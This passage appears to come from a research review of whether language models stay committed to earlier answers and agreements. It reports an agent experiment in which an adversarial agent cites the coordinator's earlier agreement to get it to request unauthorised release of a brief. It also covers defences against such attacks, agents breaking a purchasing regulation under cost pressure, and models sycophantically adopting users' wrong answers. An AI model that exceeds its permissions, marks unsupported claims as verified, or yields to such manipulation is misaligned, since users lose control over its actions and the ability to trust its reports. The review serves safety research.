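Citing the agreement raised the rate of unauthorised requests from 43.3% to 96.7%. This rise of 53.3 points (95% interval 41.7 to 65.0) is very unlikely to be due to chance. In 32 of the 60 matched pairs, the coordinator requested release only when the adversarial agent cited the agreement, and no pair showed the reverse.

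The coordinator reached a correct and supported final decision about the facts in all 120 of these conversations. It could therefore write an accurate brief and still ask to do something the user had not approved.

### How the reference arm changes the conclusion

The 53-point rise measures the effect of citing an agreement. The coordinator had agreed to the brief in both arms, so comparing them can't show whether agreeing made the coordinator more willing to release it.

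In the no-history arm, which had no earlier exchange, the coordinator requested release every time. After agreeing to the limited task, it did so 43.3% of the time. The small agreement seems to have made the larger step less likely, the opposite of the expected effect.

One possible reason is that the agreement covered only preparing the brief and having someone review the evidence. It also set conditions for calling a claim verified. A model that kept to the policy it had just stated, as Jordan suggests models do, would have less reason to request release. On this reading, the agreement restrained the coordinator until the adversarial agent presented the agreement as support for release.

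The numbers are consistent with that reading but don't establish it. The no-history conversations lacked the preliminary exchange, not just the agreement, and Boots warns that the comparison doesn't isolate commitment. The rate in those conversations was also already 100%, so an agreement could only have left it unchanged or lowered it.

The acknowledgment arm should have helped to separate the effect of agreeing from the effect of merely having an earlier exchange. But none of its coordinators requested or completed the required research and checking, and 38 of 60 marked unsupported claims as verified, so the arm was less safe than its four unauthorised requests suggest. Agreement plus appeal appears to add 90 points compared with this arm, but much of that difference could come from whether the coordinator did the job at all.

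The agreement arm is the right reference for a company deciding whether to let outside agents remind its own agent of earlier agreements. If the company is deciding whether to obtain an agreement at all, the no-history arm is more relevant. Neither comparison separates the effect of a real agreement from the effect of a claim that one exists. An additional arm with the appeal but no earlier agreement could test this, but it would need a task on which the coordinator does not already request release every time.

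The appeal resembles a conditional gate because it connects an earlier "yes" to the next step. But a user who writes "if you agreed to the brief, publish it" has given permission to publish, while the appeal in Boots's experiment came from an agent that had no authority to give permission. The result therefore applies more directly to conditions in messages or documents from outsiders than to gates written by the agent's user.

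### What else the appeal changed

In the example that Boots published, the agreement arm ends with "Please review the proposed follow-up on its merits." The appeal replaces this sentence with one stating that the earlier agreement supports checking the event details for external release.

Removing the instruction to judge the proposal on its merits could increase unauthorised requests by itself. The appeal that replaced it also mentions external release in ordinary prose, while the agreement arm specifies it only in a structured field. A small model might respond to the prose but not to the field, so the appeal may have worked partly by making the requested action clearer.

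Boots acknowledges that the appeal may have changed the request's relevance or its force as an instruction, and recommends testing several wordings of equal length. It would also help to add one arm that replaces the request for a review with a neutral sentence, and another that mentions external release without citing the agreement. If either arm raised the rate to nearly 97%, the agreement would have contributed little.

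The size of the effect also depended on the task. Citing the agreement raised the rate of unauthorised requests from 56.7% to 100% for event briefs and from 30.0% to 93.3% for resource briefs. Both tasks were fictional and came from one testbed, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

All the agents, including the adversarial one, used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with its hidden reasoning switched off. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, reasoning protected Qwen3 models from their own earlier errors. It might also reduce the effect of an appeal, although checking a permission is very different from keeping a running total.

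A larger model would not necessarily do better. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Qwen models exceeded their permission in 45.0% of runs at 4 billion parameters, 54.7% at 27 billion and 43.4% at 397 billion. These models also differed in architecture and training, and nobody reminded them of an agreement. The figures are a reason not to dismiss the result just because the model was small, but they don't show that larger models respond to the same appeal.

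An agent's earlier step can lead it to violate a policy even when no one refers to that step. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that deciding one item correctly made an agent more likely to commit a violation on a similar item in the same session. This resembles the contract example, where a model sorts an easy clause before a doubtful one. Pattern continuation could explain the effect.

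### Defences and their effect on legitimate work

Boots also tested two defences, with 80 adversarial conversations in each arm. One showed the coordinator where claims came from, including the reports behind them. The other gave it the results of trusted evidence checks and instructions to check both the evidence and what it had permission to do.

| Arm | Unauthorised requests under attack | Success on legitimate tasks |
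|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.5% | 80 of 80 |
| Sources of claims shown | 76.25% | 80 of 80 |
| Evidence and scope checked | 15.0% | 80 of 80 |

Showing the sources made the coordinator 28.75 points less safe. Perhaps the extra detail made the adversarial agent's material look more trustworthy, but the experiment didn't test this. An agent can also know who made a claim without knowing whether the user has approved an action.

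Boots planned to compare checking evidence and scope with showing the sources, and the checks lowered violations by 61.25 points. The reduction from the baseline was 32.5 points. The smaller figure is more useful for deciding whether to add the checks to an ordinary system, because showing the sources increased violations and an ordinary system would not otherwise do that.

The checks did not reduce useful work in the test. In the legitimate tasks, no agent was trying to mislead the coordinator. Half of the tasks required the coordinator to request an approved action, so an agent that refused everything would have failed them. With only 80 tasks, however, the results cannot rule out a small loss. Boots's lower bound for the change in success was −4.58 points, just within the study's preset limit of a 5-point loss.

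The experiment can't show which part of the combined defence worked. Every violation under attack was an unauthorised request rather than a factual error, so the defence helped the coordinator stay within its permissions, but the evidence checks might have contributed indirectly by making it more careful. Boots also did not test the defences with and without the appeal, so the reduction in violations doesn't show that the defences weaken the effect of citing an agreement.

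Some evidence from coding agents suggests that explicit limits on a task's scope help keep agents within it. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 reruns with explicit authorisation rules. Most of the out-of-scope actions in the original tests had not been explicitly prohibited by the user's request or the tool outputs.

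Boots's coordinator made unauthorised requests even though it could see the permission record in every arm. Stating a limit may therefore not be enough for a small model unless something also prompts it to check.

Even with the combined defence, 15% of attacks led to an unauthorised request. The outside software blocked all of these requests because it compared each one with the permission record rather than with anything the agents had written. This check is safer than one that only looks for a "yes" in the model's answer.

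### When a workplace agent changes its recommendation

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested what happens when someone challenges an agent's first decision. Twelve models played a company's purchasing assistant. The system prompt described a state regulation on environmentally certified suppliers, and an employee asked which of five suppliers to use for printer toner. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

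The assistant followed the rule if it recommended a certified supplier. It did not buy anything, so this is a weaker test of action than a tool call. But the certification list makes the choice easy to score, and two other models agreed closely with the judge model about which supplier the assistant had chosen.

Across the study's basic conditions, the models followed the rule between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Mentioning a small, unlikely fine often made them less likely to follow it. With an "unlikely" audit and a $2,400 fine, DeepSeek V3.2 followed a neutrally worded version of the rule 20% of the time, compared with 71% when the prompt mentioned no fine. The researchers suggest that the fine turned a legal duty into a cost, one cheaper than complying, since they put the expected fine at $480 and using the certified supplier added $2,400.

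In the two-turn tests, the employee's next message depended on the assistant's first answer. If the assistant had followed the rule, the employee might complain about the cost or say that a manager wanted the cheapest option. If it had broken the rule, the employee might point to the regulation. The employee could instead ask the assistant to double-check, and this request was worded the same way in both cases.

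The double-check gives the clearest evidence that the first answer mattered. Seven models had results for both starting points with the small fine. For each, we can add the share that kept following the rule to the share that kept breaking it. This sum, like the measure used by Simhi and colleagues, would be 1 if the first answer made no difference. It ranged from 1.38 for Kimi K2.5 to 2.00 for Nemotron 3 Super.

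Every conversation began with the same request, and only the order of the suppliers varied, so differences between questions can't explain this persistence. But some of the rates come from a handful of conversations, and the assistant may have had good reasons to repeat its answer. Its first reply also contained an argument for one supplier, which it could reuse.

### Holding a position after resisting pressure

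Okamoto and colleagues then tested whether a model that had already resisted pressure would hold its position better. The model had a standing instruction to obey all laws "regardless of user request".

When the fine was small and the employee's first message contained no pressure, DeepSeek followed the rule again after a manager's order in 25% of conversations. This rose to 95% when DeepSeek had already followed the rule despite a first message saying that a manager wanted the cheapest supplier. The researchers interpret this as commitment, because resisting the initial pressure seemed to strengthen DeepSeek's position.

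Both percentages include only conversations in which DeepSeek followed the rule at first, so selection could explain some of the gap. The early pressure may have left only the conversations in which DeepSeek's replies were firmest.

The first-turn results allow a check on this. The table's second column is the share of conversations that passed the first turn under pressure, multiplied by the share of those that also passed the second. This figure covers every conversation that started with pressure and produced a clear recommendation.

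| Model | Passed first turn under manager pressure | Passed both turns, of all that started under pressure | Passed second turn, of those that passed the first without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92% | 87% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 64% | 31% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100% | 80% | 46% |
| Mistral Small | 75% | 21% | 13% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 24% | 0% | 50% |

Without early pressure, the share of conversations that passed both turns can't exceed the figure in the last column, because some may have failed the first turn. So for DeepSeek, the gap is at least 62 points even counting the conversations that gave way immediately. Selection can't produce a gap that large when 92% of the conversations passed.

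Small samples are a bigger concern. Each first-turn rate comes from at most 25 conversations, and Okamoto and colleagues advise against interpreting individual cells. For GLM, the effect went in the opposite direction. When the prompt mentioned no fine, DeepSeek's rate was 89% without early pressure and 83% with it, so the effect disappeared, though the rate had little room to rise.

The kind of earlier pressure also mattered. DeepSeek held its position against the manager's order in 82% of conversations after resisting a blunt instruction to use the cheapest supplier, but in only 14% after resisting a complaint about a tight budget. Rates were high when the first message had already asked for roughly what the manager later ordered.

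This looks more like a model declining the same request twice than one becoming more resolute in general. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect when they placed invented refusals before a repeated request. The model could be keeping to its stated policy, continuing a pattern or reusing the reason it gave the first time. It might also have become more suspicious of an employee who kept invoking a manager.

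### Violations that are harder to correct

Okamoto and colleagues report the reverse effect in Kimi K2.5. When asked to double-check, Kimi recommended a certified supplier 62% of the time if it had broken the rule without pressure, but only 20% of the time if it had broken the rule after the employee complained about the budget.

The 62% recovery rate matches the test without the standing instruction to obey the law, but the 20% rate comes from the test with it. When both conditions included the instruction, recovery fell from 50% to 20%, a drop of 30 points rather than 42.

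Even that drop rests on very little evidence. Under budget pressure, Kimi followed the rule in 76% of at most 25 conversations, so it broke the rule in no more than six. The 20% recovery rate is consistent with one correction in five violations, and a second correction would have doubled it. Kimi's recovery rate was 80% when the pressure was instead a story about another office that had escaped an audit. Budget pressure hardly changed recovery in Mistral or GLM.

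Selection could matter more here because so few conversations remain. Violations that happen despite a standing instruction may contain quite different arguments from those that happen without one. Comparing the two groups would then mix the effect of the pressure with the effect of what the assistant wrote in its first reply.

A simpler explanation is that the complaint about the budget is still in the transcript when the employee asks for a double-check. The assistant therefore has the same reason to choose the cheap supplier again, even if it has no commitment to its first recommendation. When the employee said outright that the regulation required a certified supplier, Kimi corrected every violation made under budget pressure, so these violations were hard to correct only with weaker prompts.

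A better test would use the same first recommendation, word for word, in every conversation and vary only whether the employee's opening message complained about the budget. To rule out an unresolved complaint as the explanation, the employee could then say in half of the conversations that the budget problem had been solved. If the assistant still defended the cheap supplier more often after the opening complaint, its earlier choice would be a more plausible cause.

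## Experiments that alter what the model appears to have said

An experimenter can write the first answer into the transcript so that it is the same in every conversation. Other experiments keep the question the same but hide the model's real answer or attribute it to someone else. Freedman and Fraser, whose subjects were people, could not make a resident remember agreeing to a sign that nobody had mentioned.

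Editing the record separates the effect of an answer from the effect of whatever led the model to give it. In the contract example, a model that reads the definition broadly will tend to say "yes" to the easy clause and also to mark the harder one, even if the first answer has no influence on the second. Suppose it marks the harder clause in 70% of the conversations in which it said "yes" and 20% of those in which it said "no". If the experimenter instead writes in "yes" or "no" at random, the rates might become 50% and 40%. The effect of the recorded answer is then 10 percentage points:

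effect = p(comply | x, planted "yes") − p(comply | x, planted "no")

The rest of the original 50-point gap came from the model's reading of the definition.

A model may recognise that it would never have written a planted reply and disregard it, in which case the experiment will miss an effect that a real answer would have had. A planted answer can also act as a hint, because a model that is unsure of a fact may reasonably treat any answer in the transcript as evidence. None of the studies below reports how often models noticed that a reply had been planted.

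### Hiding the first answer

In the city-latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B answered twice. The second prompt showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. It also included advice attributed to another, fictitious model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

| Advice | Changed a visible answer | Changed a hidden answer |
|---|---|---|
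| Disagreed | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Blank | 0% | about 12% |
| Agreed | 0% | close to 0% |

The published averages imply the 12% rate. Blank advice gave the model no new information after its first answer. The model still sometimes changed a hidden answer, because its replies vary from one try to the next, but it never changed a visible one. It was also about 21 points more confident in visible answers than an ideal reasoner would have been. For hidden answers, the excess was almost zero.

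The visible first answer lost its influence when Kumaran and colleagues credited it to another model. That influence is therefore hard to explain by treating the answer as a hint, because another model's answer would be better evidence than the model's own earlier answer to the same question, which added no new information.

They also tested whether text in the context window outweighs what a model learned in training. They invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so both the facts and the first answer were in the context. The model still changed its first answer less often when that answer was visible than when it was hidden (17.2% against 33.2%).

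One flaw is that the prompts differed in more than the answer. In the hidden version, the prompt included a notice that "xx" had replaced the model's original answer, which might itself make a model reconsider. Asking the question in a fresh conversation would be a cleaner baseline.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed an answer less often when it was visible than when it was hidden. But all of these models are old, and an answer's supposed author may affect newer ones less.

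### A moral judgement credited to the model

Wang and Koch tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get a scarce hospital bed. These dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so a planted position can't easily hint at one.

Each model rated each dilemma from 1 to 7, and the researchers estimated how likely it was to give each rating. They then asked again, adding one line about a rating other than the model's most likely answer. The line called this rating the model's previous answer, told the model to consider and evaluate it, or said that some people had suggested it. In a separate comparison, the line described the rating as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI assistant.

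Wang and Koch counted a planted rating as adopted if the model now gave it a higher probability than its original favourite. They then challenged the adopted ratings with an argument for the original favourite. The last column shows how often the model still favoured the planted rating after the challenge.

| Model | Own answer | Told to consider it | Some people suggest it | User's answer | Another AI's answer | Kept after challenge |
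|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.7% | 75.9% | 29.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7% | 54.5% | 36.3% | 60.8% | 48.8% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100.0% | 89.5% | 46.6% | 100.0% | 61.2% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 96.6% | 30.2% | 17.6% | 10.2% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.4% | 84.8% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.9% | 53.2% | 9.0% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41.6% | 73.2% | 28.4% | 12.8% | 13.9% | 28% |
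| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 53.8% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 47% |

This seems to be the closest any published experiment comes to comparing commitment with instruction following, and the result depends on the model. In GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5, the claim about the model's own past led to more adoption than the instruction did, by about 10 to 25 points. In the other five models, the instruction led to more adoption, by 32 to 79 points.

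The instruction told the model only to consider the rating, so it is surprising that Phi-4 adopted it 96.6% of the time. The reply format may partly explain this. Each reply had to start with a digit, so a model asked to evaluate position 3 might have written "3" simply to name the position it was about to discuss. The researchers scored the first digit, so they would have counted that reply as adoption.

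Comparing ratings credited to the model with ratings credited to the user is cleaner, because only the supposed author changes. Crediting the rating to the model rather than the user raised adoption by 47 points in GPT-4o, 28 in Qwen-3.7-Max and 19 in DeepSeek-V3.2, but by 7 points or less in the other five models. No model adopted the rating more often when it was credited to the user. Sycophancy alone therefore can't explain the effect in the three models where it was large.

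### Why newer models may look less committed

Wang and Koch's choice of which ratings to plant may explain some of the gap they found between older and newer models. Their method excludes ratings that the model originally had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving, but judging by the trial counts, they do not seem to have applied this filter to every model.

GPT-4o was tested on about 145 planted ratings in each condition. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were each tested on 468, covering all six alternatives on all 78 dilemmas. The ratings planted for GPT-4o were therefore probably more plausible, which matters because several models were less likely to adopt a rating the further it was from their original favourite. In Sonnet 4.5, each extra step on the scale roughly halved the odds of adoption.

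The filter can't explain the whole difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 received about 424 of the 468 alternatives and still adopted 80% of the ratings credited to it. Phi-4 received only about 205 and adopted 18%.

The newer models may also not have treated the planted rating as their own, since it appeared in the user's message and no earlier reply in the transcript supported it. The low adoption rate could reflect this, or it could mean that earlier answers have little influence on these models. Writing the rating into the model's own turn would make it more believable that the model had given it, and would help separate the two explanations.

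The mismatch also affects a follow-up on 20 dilemmas, in which Wang and Koch traced the effect to the word "your". GPT-4o adopted 80.6% of the planted ratings when the line described them as its own previous answer and 10.8% when the line mentioned only an earlier response. But the first figure comes from 31 trials and the second from 120, so the two conditions can't have used exactly the same set of planted ratings.

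Comparing the neutral line with a version that added only "your" appears to avoid this problem. Adoption rose from 10.8% to 24.2% in GPT-4o and from 10.0% to 35.8% in Qwen-3.7-Max, but changed little in the two GPT-5.4 models. The word seems to affect adoption in some models, though its effect in GPT-4o is much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

### Does the planted position survive a challenge?

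After seeing an argument for their original favourite, seven of the eight models abandoned most of the planted ratings they had adopted. Wang and Koch report persistence rates by framing only for GPT-4o. These ranged from 23% to 32% across the three framings, and were about 24% whether the rating was attributed to the model, the user or another AI. The researchers conclude that framing affects whether a model adopts a position but not whether it keeps it.

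One reason to doubt that conclusion is that the challenge was a separate request rather than the next turn of the same conversation. It repeated the planted rating and added the counterargument, but left out the reply in which the model had adopted the rating. The persistence rate therefore measures how well a claim about the past holds up against an argument, not whether a model defends something it has just said.

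The main text says the challenge repeated the original framing line, but an appendix describes the challenge as identical across framings. If the whole prompt was identical, similar persistence rates are unsurprising.

Selection could also hide a difference in persistence. GPT-4o adopted 90% of the ratings presented as its own and only 29% of those presented as a suggestion. The adopted suggestions were probably easier to accept on average, so they should also be easier to keep. Equal persistence in the two groups might therefore mean that the claim about its own past helped GPT-4o keep less plausible ratings. The researchers could check this by comparing persistence for the same ratings on the same dilemmas.

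### Falsely claiming that the model agreed

A model can check a claim about what it said earlier when the real conversation is in its context window. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond in this situation to a false claim that they had agreed earlier. They gave eight models 200 questions in four-turn conversations, with hidden reasoning switched off.

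In the first turn, the user asked a question without stating a view. In the next three, the user pushed for a particular answer, first doubting the model's reply, then returning to the preferred answer, and finally asking for plain confirmation. When the question had a known answer, the user pushed for a wrong one.

The three pushes had the same wording in all 13 conditions. In the plain condition, the user only repeated the preferred answer. In the others, the user added a sentence before each push, such as one expressing an emotion or claiming expertise. In the false-history condition, the user used this sentence to claim that the model had agreed earlier in the conversation and to ask why it was backtracking.

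The false claim did not persuade models more often than plain repetition did. Models endorsed the pushed answer in the final turn in 13.1% of conversations with the claim and 15.0% of those with plain repetition. Each rate comes from 1,430 conversations in which the model had not endorsed that answer at the start. If we treat the conversations as independent, the 95% interval for the difference (claim minus repetition) is about −4.4 to +0.7 percentage points.

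A related sentence stating that the user and the model had already established the answer did even worse, at 10.4%. The most effective addition, a claim that everyone else agreed with the user, reached only 17.4%.

The researchers report the comparison between the false claim and plain repetition only for all tasks and models together. Their rates by task and model combine all 13 conditions, so they show where models gave way but not whether the false claim made a difference there.

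| Task | Endorsed the pushed answer | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 1.3% | Grok-4.3, 0.0% | MiniMax-M3, 3.6% |
| Easy-to-check puzzles | 6.4% | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.0% | GLM-5.2, 20.0% |
| Systems of equations | 6.4% | Claude Sonnet 5, 0.0% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 15.0% |
| Hard-to-check puzzles | 29.7% | Grok-4.3, 10.5% | GLM-5.2, 57.8% |
| Quantities nobody knows | 8.0% | Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet 5, 0.0% | Gemini 3 Flash, 35.6% |
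| Contested policies | 13.1% | Grok-4.3, 0.4% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 51.4% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% | Grok-4.3, 38.6% | Gemini 3 Flash, 99.5% |

Just over half of the endorsements came from personal choices, such as whether to relax with a bath or a walk. The overall comparison therefore depends heavily on questions where agreeing with the user does little harm. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed nearly every pushed choice under all conditions, so a false claim could hardly have raised its rate. The claim could also have raised endorsement on hard puzzles and lowered it on personal choices without changing the total much.

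The user's claim that the model had already agreed was sometimes true when repeated, because a model that gave way at the first push had agreed by then. But across all conditions, 84% of final-turn endorsements first appeared right after the first push, when the model's only earlier reply contradicted the claim.

Reminding a small model of a real agreement had a large effect in Boots's experiment with agents. Because the tasks, models and wording all differed between experiments, this result doesn't establish that an appeal works only when the agreement is real. To test that, an experimenter could use the same appeal in two groups of conversations and write the agreement into the transcripts of only one group.

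### How firmly an earlier answer holds

The same conversations show how often models abandon an answer they actually gave. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared hard-to-check puzzles that a model usually solved with ones it usually got wrong. When the model correctly answered a puzzle it usually solved, it later accepted the user's wrong answer in 3.0% of conversations. The rate was 38.6% when it correctly answered, perhaps by luck, a puzzle it usually got wrong, and 34.7% when its first answer to such a puzzle was wrong.

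Having stated the correct answer therefore did little to protect a model against the user's pushing unless the model could reliably work that answer out. Stating an answer may still have an effect, but these results can't isolate it, because the models had nearly always given some answer of their own before the user pushed a different one. A control would need to hide that earlier answer from the model, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

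With maximum reasoning, the two models tested never accepted the user's wrong answer on puzzles or equations. On personal choices, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed around 90%.

Excluding the two conditions in which the user's mood changed, the models endorsed the pushed answer at the second or third turn in 2,343 conversations. By the fourth turn, they had withdrawn about 19% of those endorsements, even though the user was still pushing. The share ranged from 3.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna. On questions with a known answer, the model returned to the correct answer in fewer than a quarter of withdrawals. In the rest, it gave a different answer or took no position.

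Such withdrawals are frequent, which suggests that some models have only a weak tendency to stay consistent with an earlier "yes", at least when hidden reasoning is switched off.

### When the user sounds certain

A user who cites an earlier agreement also sounds sure of the next step, and that confidence might increase compliance even if the agreement doesn't matter. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied this kind of effect. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and turned each into ten statements, such as a plain claim or the same claim preceded by "I believe" or "I am convinced". Some statements reported the belief as "the user's" instead, and half of them denied the claim.

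GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two judge models scored every reply for sycophancy from 0 to 15 by adding up ratings for five signs, such as flattery and excessive agreement.

Questions produced scores near zero, and statements produced clearly higher scores. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's plain-language account of the work, reports a gap of 24 percentage points on the scoring scale, which taken literally would be 3.6 points out of 15. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with the study's median score of 1, because ten of every eleven prompts were statements. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

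Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A plain question expresses no opinion for a reply to agree with or flatter. A more informative test would check whether the model's answer changed from "no" to "yes" when the user stated a view.

Dubois and colleagues also conclude that sycophancy rises with the user's certainty, because scores were lowest for plain statements, higher for beliefs and highest for convictions. But a plain statement such as "al dente pasta is better" arguably sounds more certain than "I believe that al dente pasta is better". The step from belief to conviction tests certainty most clearly, and it raised the odds of a higher score by only about 10%, whereas the step from plain statement to belief more than doubled them. Mentioning that someone holds the view may therefore matter more than how strongly they hold it.

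Claims worded as "I believe" or "I am convinced" also led to more sycophancy than the same claims attributed to "the user". In the moral-dilemma experiment, the planted line referred to "the user's" previous answer. If the user had written "my previous answer" instead, Wang and Koch might have found a smaller gap between the model's own answer and the user's.

Turning statements into questions reduced sycophancy. The odds of a higher sycophancy score fell by about 81% when a separate model rewrote the statement and passed on only the question, and by 62% when the answering model did the rewriting before it replied. Telling the model not to be sycophantic reduced the odds by 46%.

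The separate rewrite may have worked better because it removed the user's statement from the answering model's context. When the model rewrote the statement itself, the original was still there. The experiment used only single-turn conversations, so it doesn't show whether a question late in a conversation can undo the influence of an earlier claim.

The effect of phrasing is another reason to keep the target request identical in every arm of a gate experiment. Suppose the company asks "Should I mark this clause?" in a fresh conversation, but writes "You agreed with the definition, so this clause should be marked" after two gates. The second version adds an appeal to an earlier agreement and replaces a question with the user's opinion. If the model marks the clause more often, the company can't tell which change was responsible.

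## Measurements of long conversations, in answers and inside the model

Suppose the company asks a model whether to mark the doubtful clause, has it sort forty other clauses, and then asks about the doubtful clause again. This before-and-after design suits long conversations because the experimenter fixes only the first and last questions and leaves the conversation between them uncontrolled.

But an answer can change for no particular reason. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so one fresh conversation may produce a "yes" and the next a "no". If a model answers "yes" with probability p, two separate requests produce different answers with this probability:

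chance of a different answer = 2p(1 − p)

If a model says "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, two independent answers will differ 18% of the time. An experimenter who finds that 18% of such answers changed over a long conversation may therefore have measured only random variation. Asking again in a fresh conversation, and again after a neutral conversation of the same length, would show how much change to expect anyway.

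The controls should run at the same time as the main experiment. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports that a commercial model's rate of giving to a partner it had no information about rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name had not changed.

Finer measures have the same problem. *SPASM* (2026) describes one that repeats fixed questions during a conversation and converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Drift is the distance between that embedding and the embedding of the answer given before the conversation. Two answers to the same question without any prior conversation would rarely have identical embeddings either, so the useful figure is how much the drift exceeds the distance between two such answers.

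### Changed views and changed actions

In November 2025, Geng and colleagues used the before-and-after design with four tasks. In the debate task, two models from different families started from opposing views and argued for ten rounds. In the persuasion task, one model tried to change another's mind with an assigned technique, such as citing facts or appealing to empathy. Both tasks used 30 safety-related requests and 30 moral dilemmas, each run three times.

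In the reading task, a model summarised political texts of up to 80,000 words. In the research task, it searched the web for material about the same texts. It answered 51 political survey questions before and after.

The researchers measured stated views and actions separately. They measured views by having the model choose between two opposing statements. To measure actions, they asked it what it would do or gave it a set of tools to choose from, and GPT-5-mini judged which side the choice favoured. For example, picking a vegan restaurant would count as support for veganism. The table gives the share of views and actions that changed.

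| Model | Views, debate | Views, reading | Views, research | Actions, debate | Actions, reading | Actions, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% | 40.6% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% | 40.0% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4 | | 27.2% | 10.8% | | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 13.0% | 9.5% | | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
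| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 17.8% | 15.6% | 10.8% |

Persuasion changed even more of GPT-5's stated views, between 60.8% and 72.7% depending on the technique. Its actions changed in 40.0% to 43.9% of cases, with little difference between techniques.

### How much of the change is ordinary variation

The main results have neither of the two controls, and no later study appears to have repeated the experiment with them. The missing controls matter most for the smaller figures. GPT-OSS-120B changed between 22.8% and 24.4% of its stated views in the debate and under each of the five persuasion techniques. A model that gives its usual answer 86% of the time would change about 24% of its answers when asked twice with no conversation in between.

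GPT-5's figures are too high for that explanation alone, because two independent answers to the same question differ at most half the time. But Geng and colleagues kept only questions on which the two models disagreed, and this selection could raise the figures. If two models each answer "yes" 95% of the time, they will disagree on about 10% of questions, and in each disagreement one of them has given its rare "no". When the experimenter asks again, that model will nearly always answer "yes".

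If the answers used to select a question were also used as the "before" answers, about half of them would change even without a debate. The share would be higher for whichever model gave more of the rare answers. Jordan avoided this problem by measuring the cold rate again after choosing the requests.

Comparisons within the study can partly replace the missing controls. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its views when the other model cited facts and 54.7% in the debate. Ordinary variation and selection should affect both figures equally, so the 18-point difference is probably an effect of persuasion.

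GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated political views after the research task, so its answers to those questions must be very stable. Most of the 13.5% change after reading was therefore probably a real effect.

The action results are less convincing. In all six models, the share of actions that changed after research was within five percentage points of the share that changed after reading, even where reading changed far more stated views than research did. Constant noise in the action measure would produce this pattern. If GPT-5-mini misjudged one action in ten, an unchanged action would appear to have changed 18% of the time.

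Geng and colleagues also report that reading a political text moved the models' stated views towards the politics of that text. The models started out leaning progressive, so random changes would mostly have made their views more conservative. Movement towards the progressive texts is therefore better evidence that the reading had an effect.

### Early changes in views, later changes in actions

The researchers also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Stated views changed early and then levelled off, while changes in actions kept growing. Ordinary variation doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so this growth is good evidence that the accumulating conversation affected the models' actions. The early change in stated views is harder to interpret, because ordinary variation would show up in full the first time the experimenter asked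 again.

This order could reflect progressive commitment, with the model first agreeing and then acting on its agreement. It could also mean that changing an action takes more persuasion. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0% of its actions after debate but 24.9% of its stated views, so the changed actions can't all have followed from changed statements.

The debate result is some evidence against commitment to an opening position. GPT-5 had ten rounds to defend its view, yet its answer changed in more than half of cases. A model that strongly tends to stay consistent should have changed its answer less often. But GPT-5 may have conceded during the debate and then stayed consistent with that concession. An experimenter could test this by deleting the concession from the transcript before asking again.

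Geng and colleagues tested whether models in the reading task change their views because of relevant information in the text. For each survey question, they blanked out the 10 to 200 most relevant sentences. With three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its views after reading the full version and 83.3% to 90.0% after reading the blanked versions. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than its specific information about the topic.

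But when Grok 4 received only the ten most relevant sentences, it still changed 76.7% of its views. Those sentences were enough to produce most of the effect, although they weren't necessary for it. Each figure seems to come from 30 cases, so the gap between 90.0% and 76.7% is four cases. It would also have been useful to test a long text on an unrelated subject.

### A calibration error that fell without any learning

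*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether models become more or less confident as they elaborate on their own answers. In one condition, the model answered a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. In another, it answered the same question afresh in five separate conversations.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points over the continued conversation and by 0.4 across the fresh ones. The changes in Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were under one point and could be due to chance. Nearly all of Claude's fall came from open-ended questions, which made up only five of the 15 questions per model. The prompt that elicited confidence appeared once per conversation, so it is unclear how the study obtained a value for every turn.

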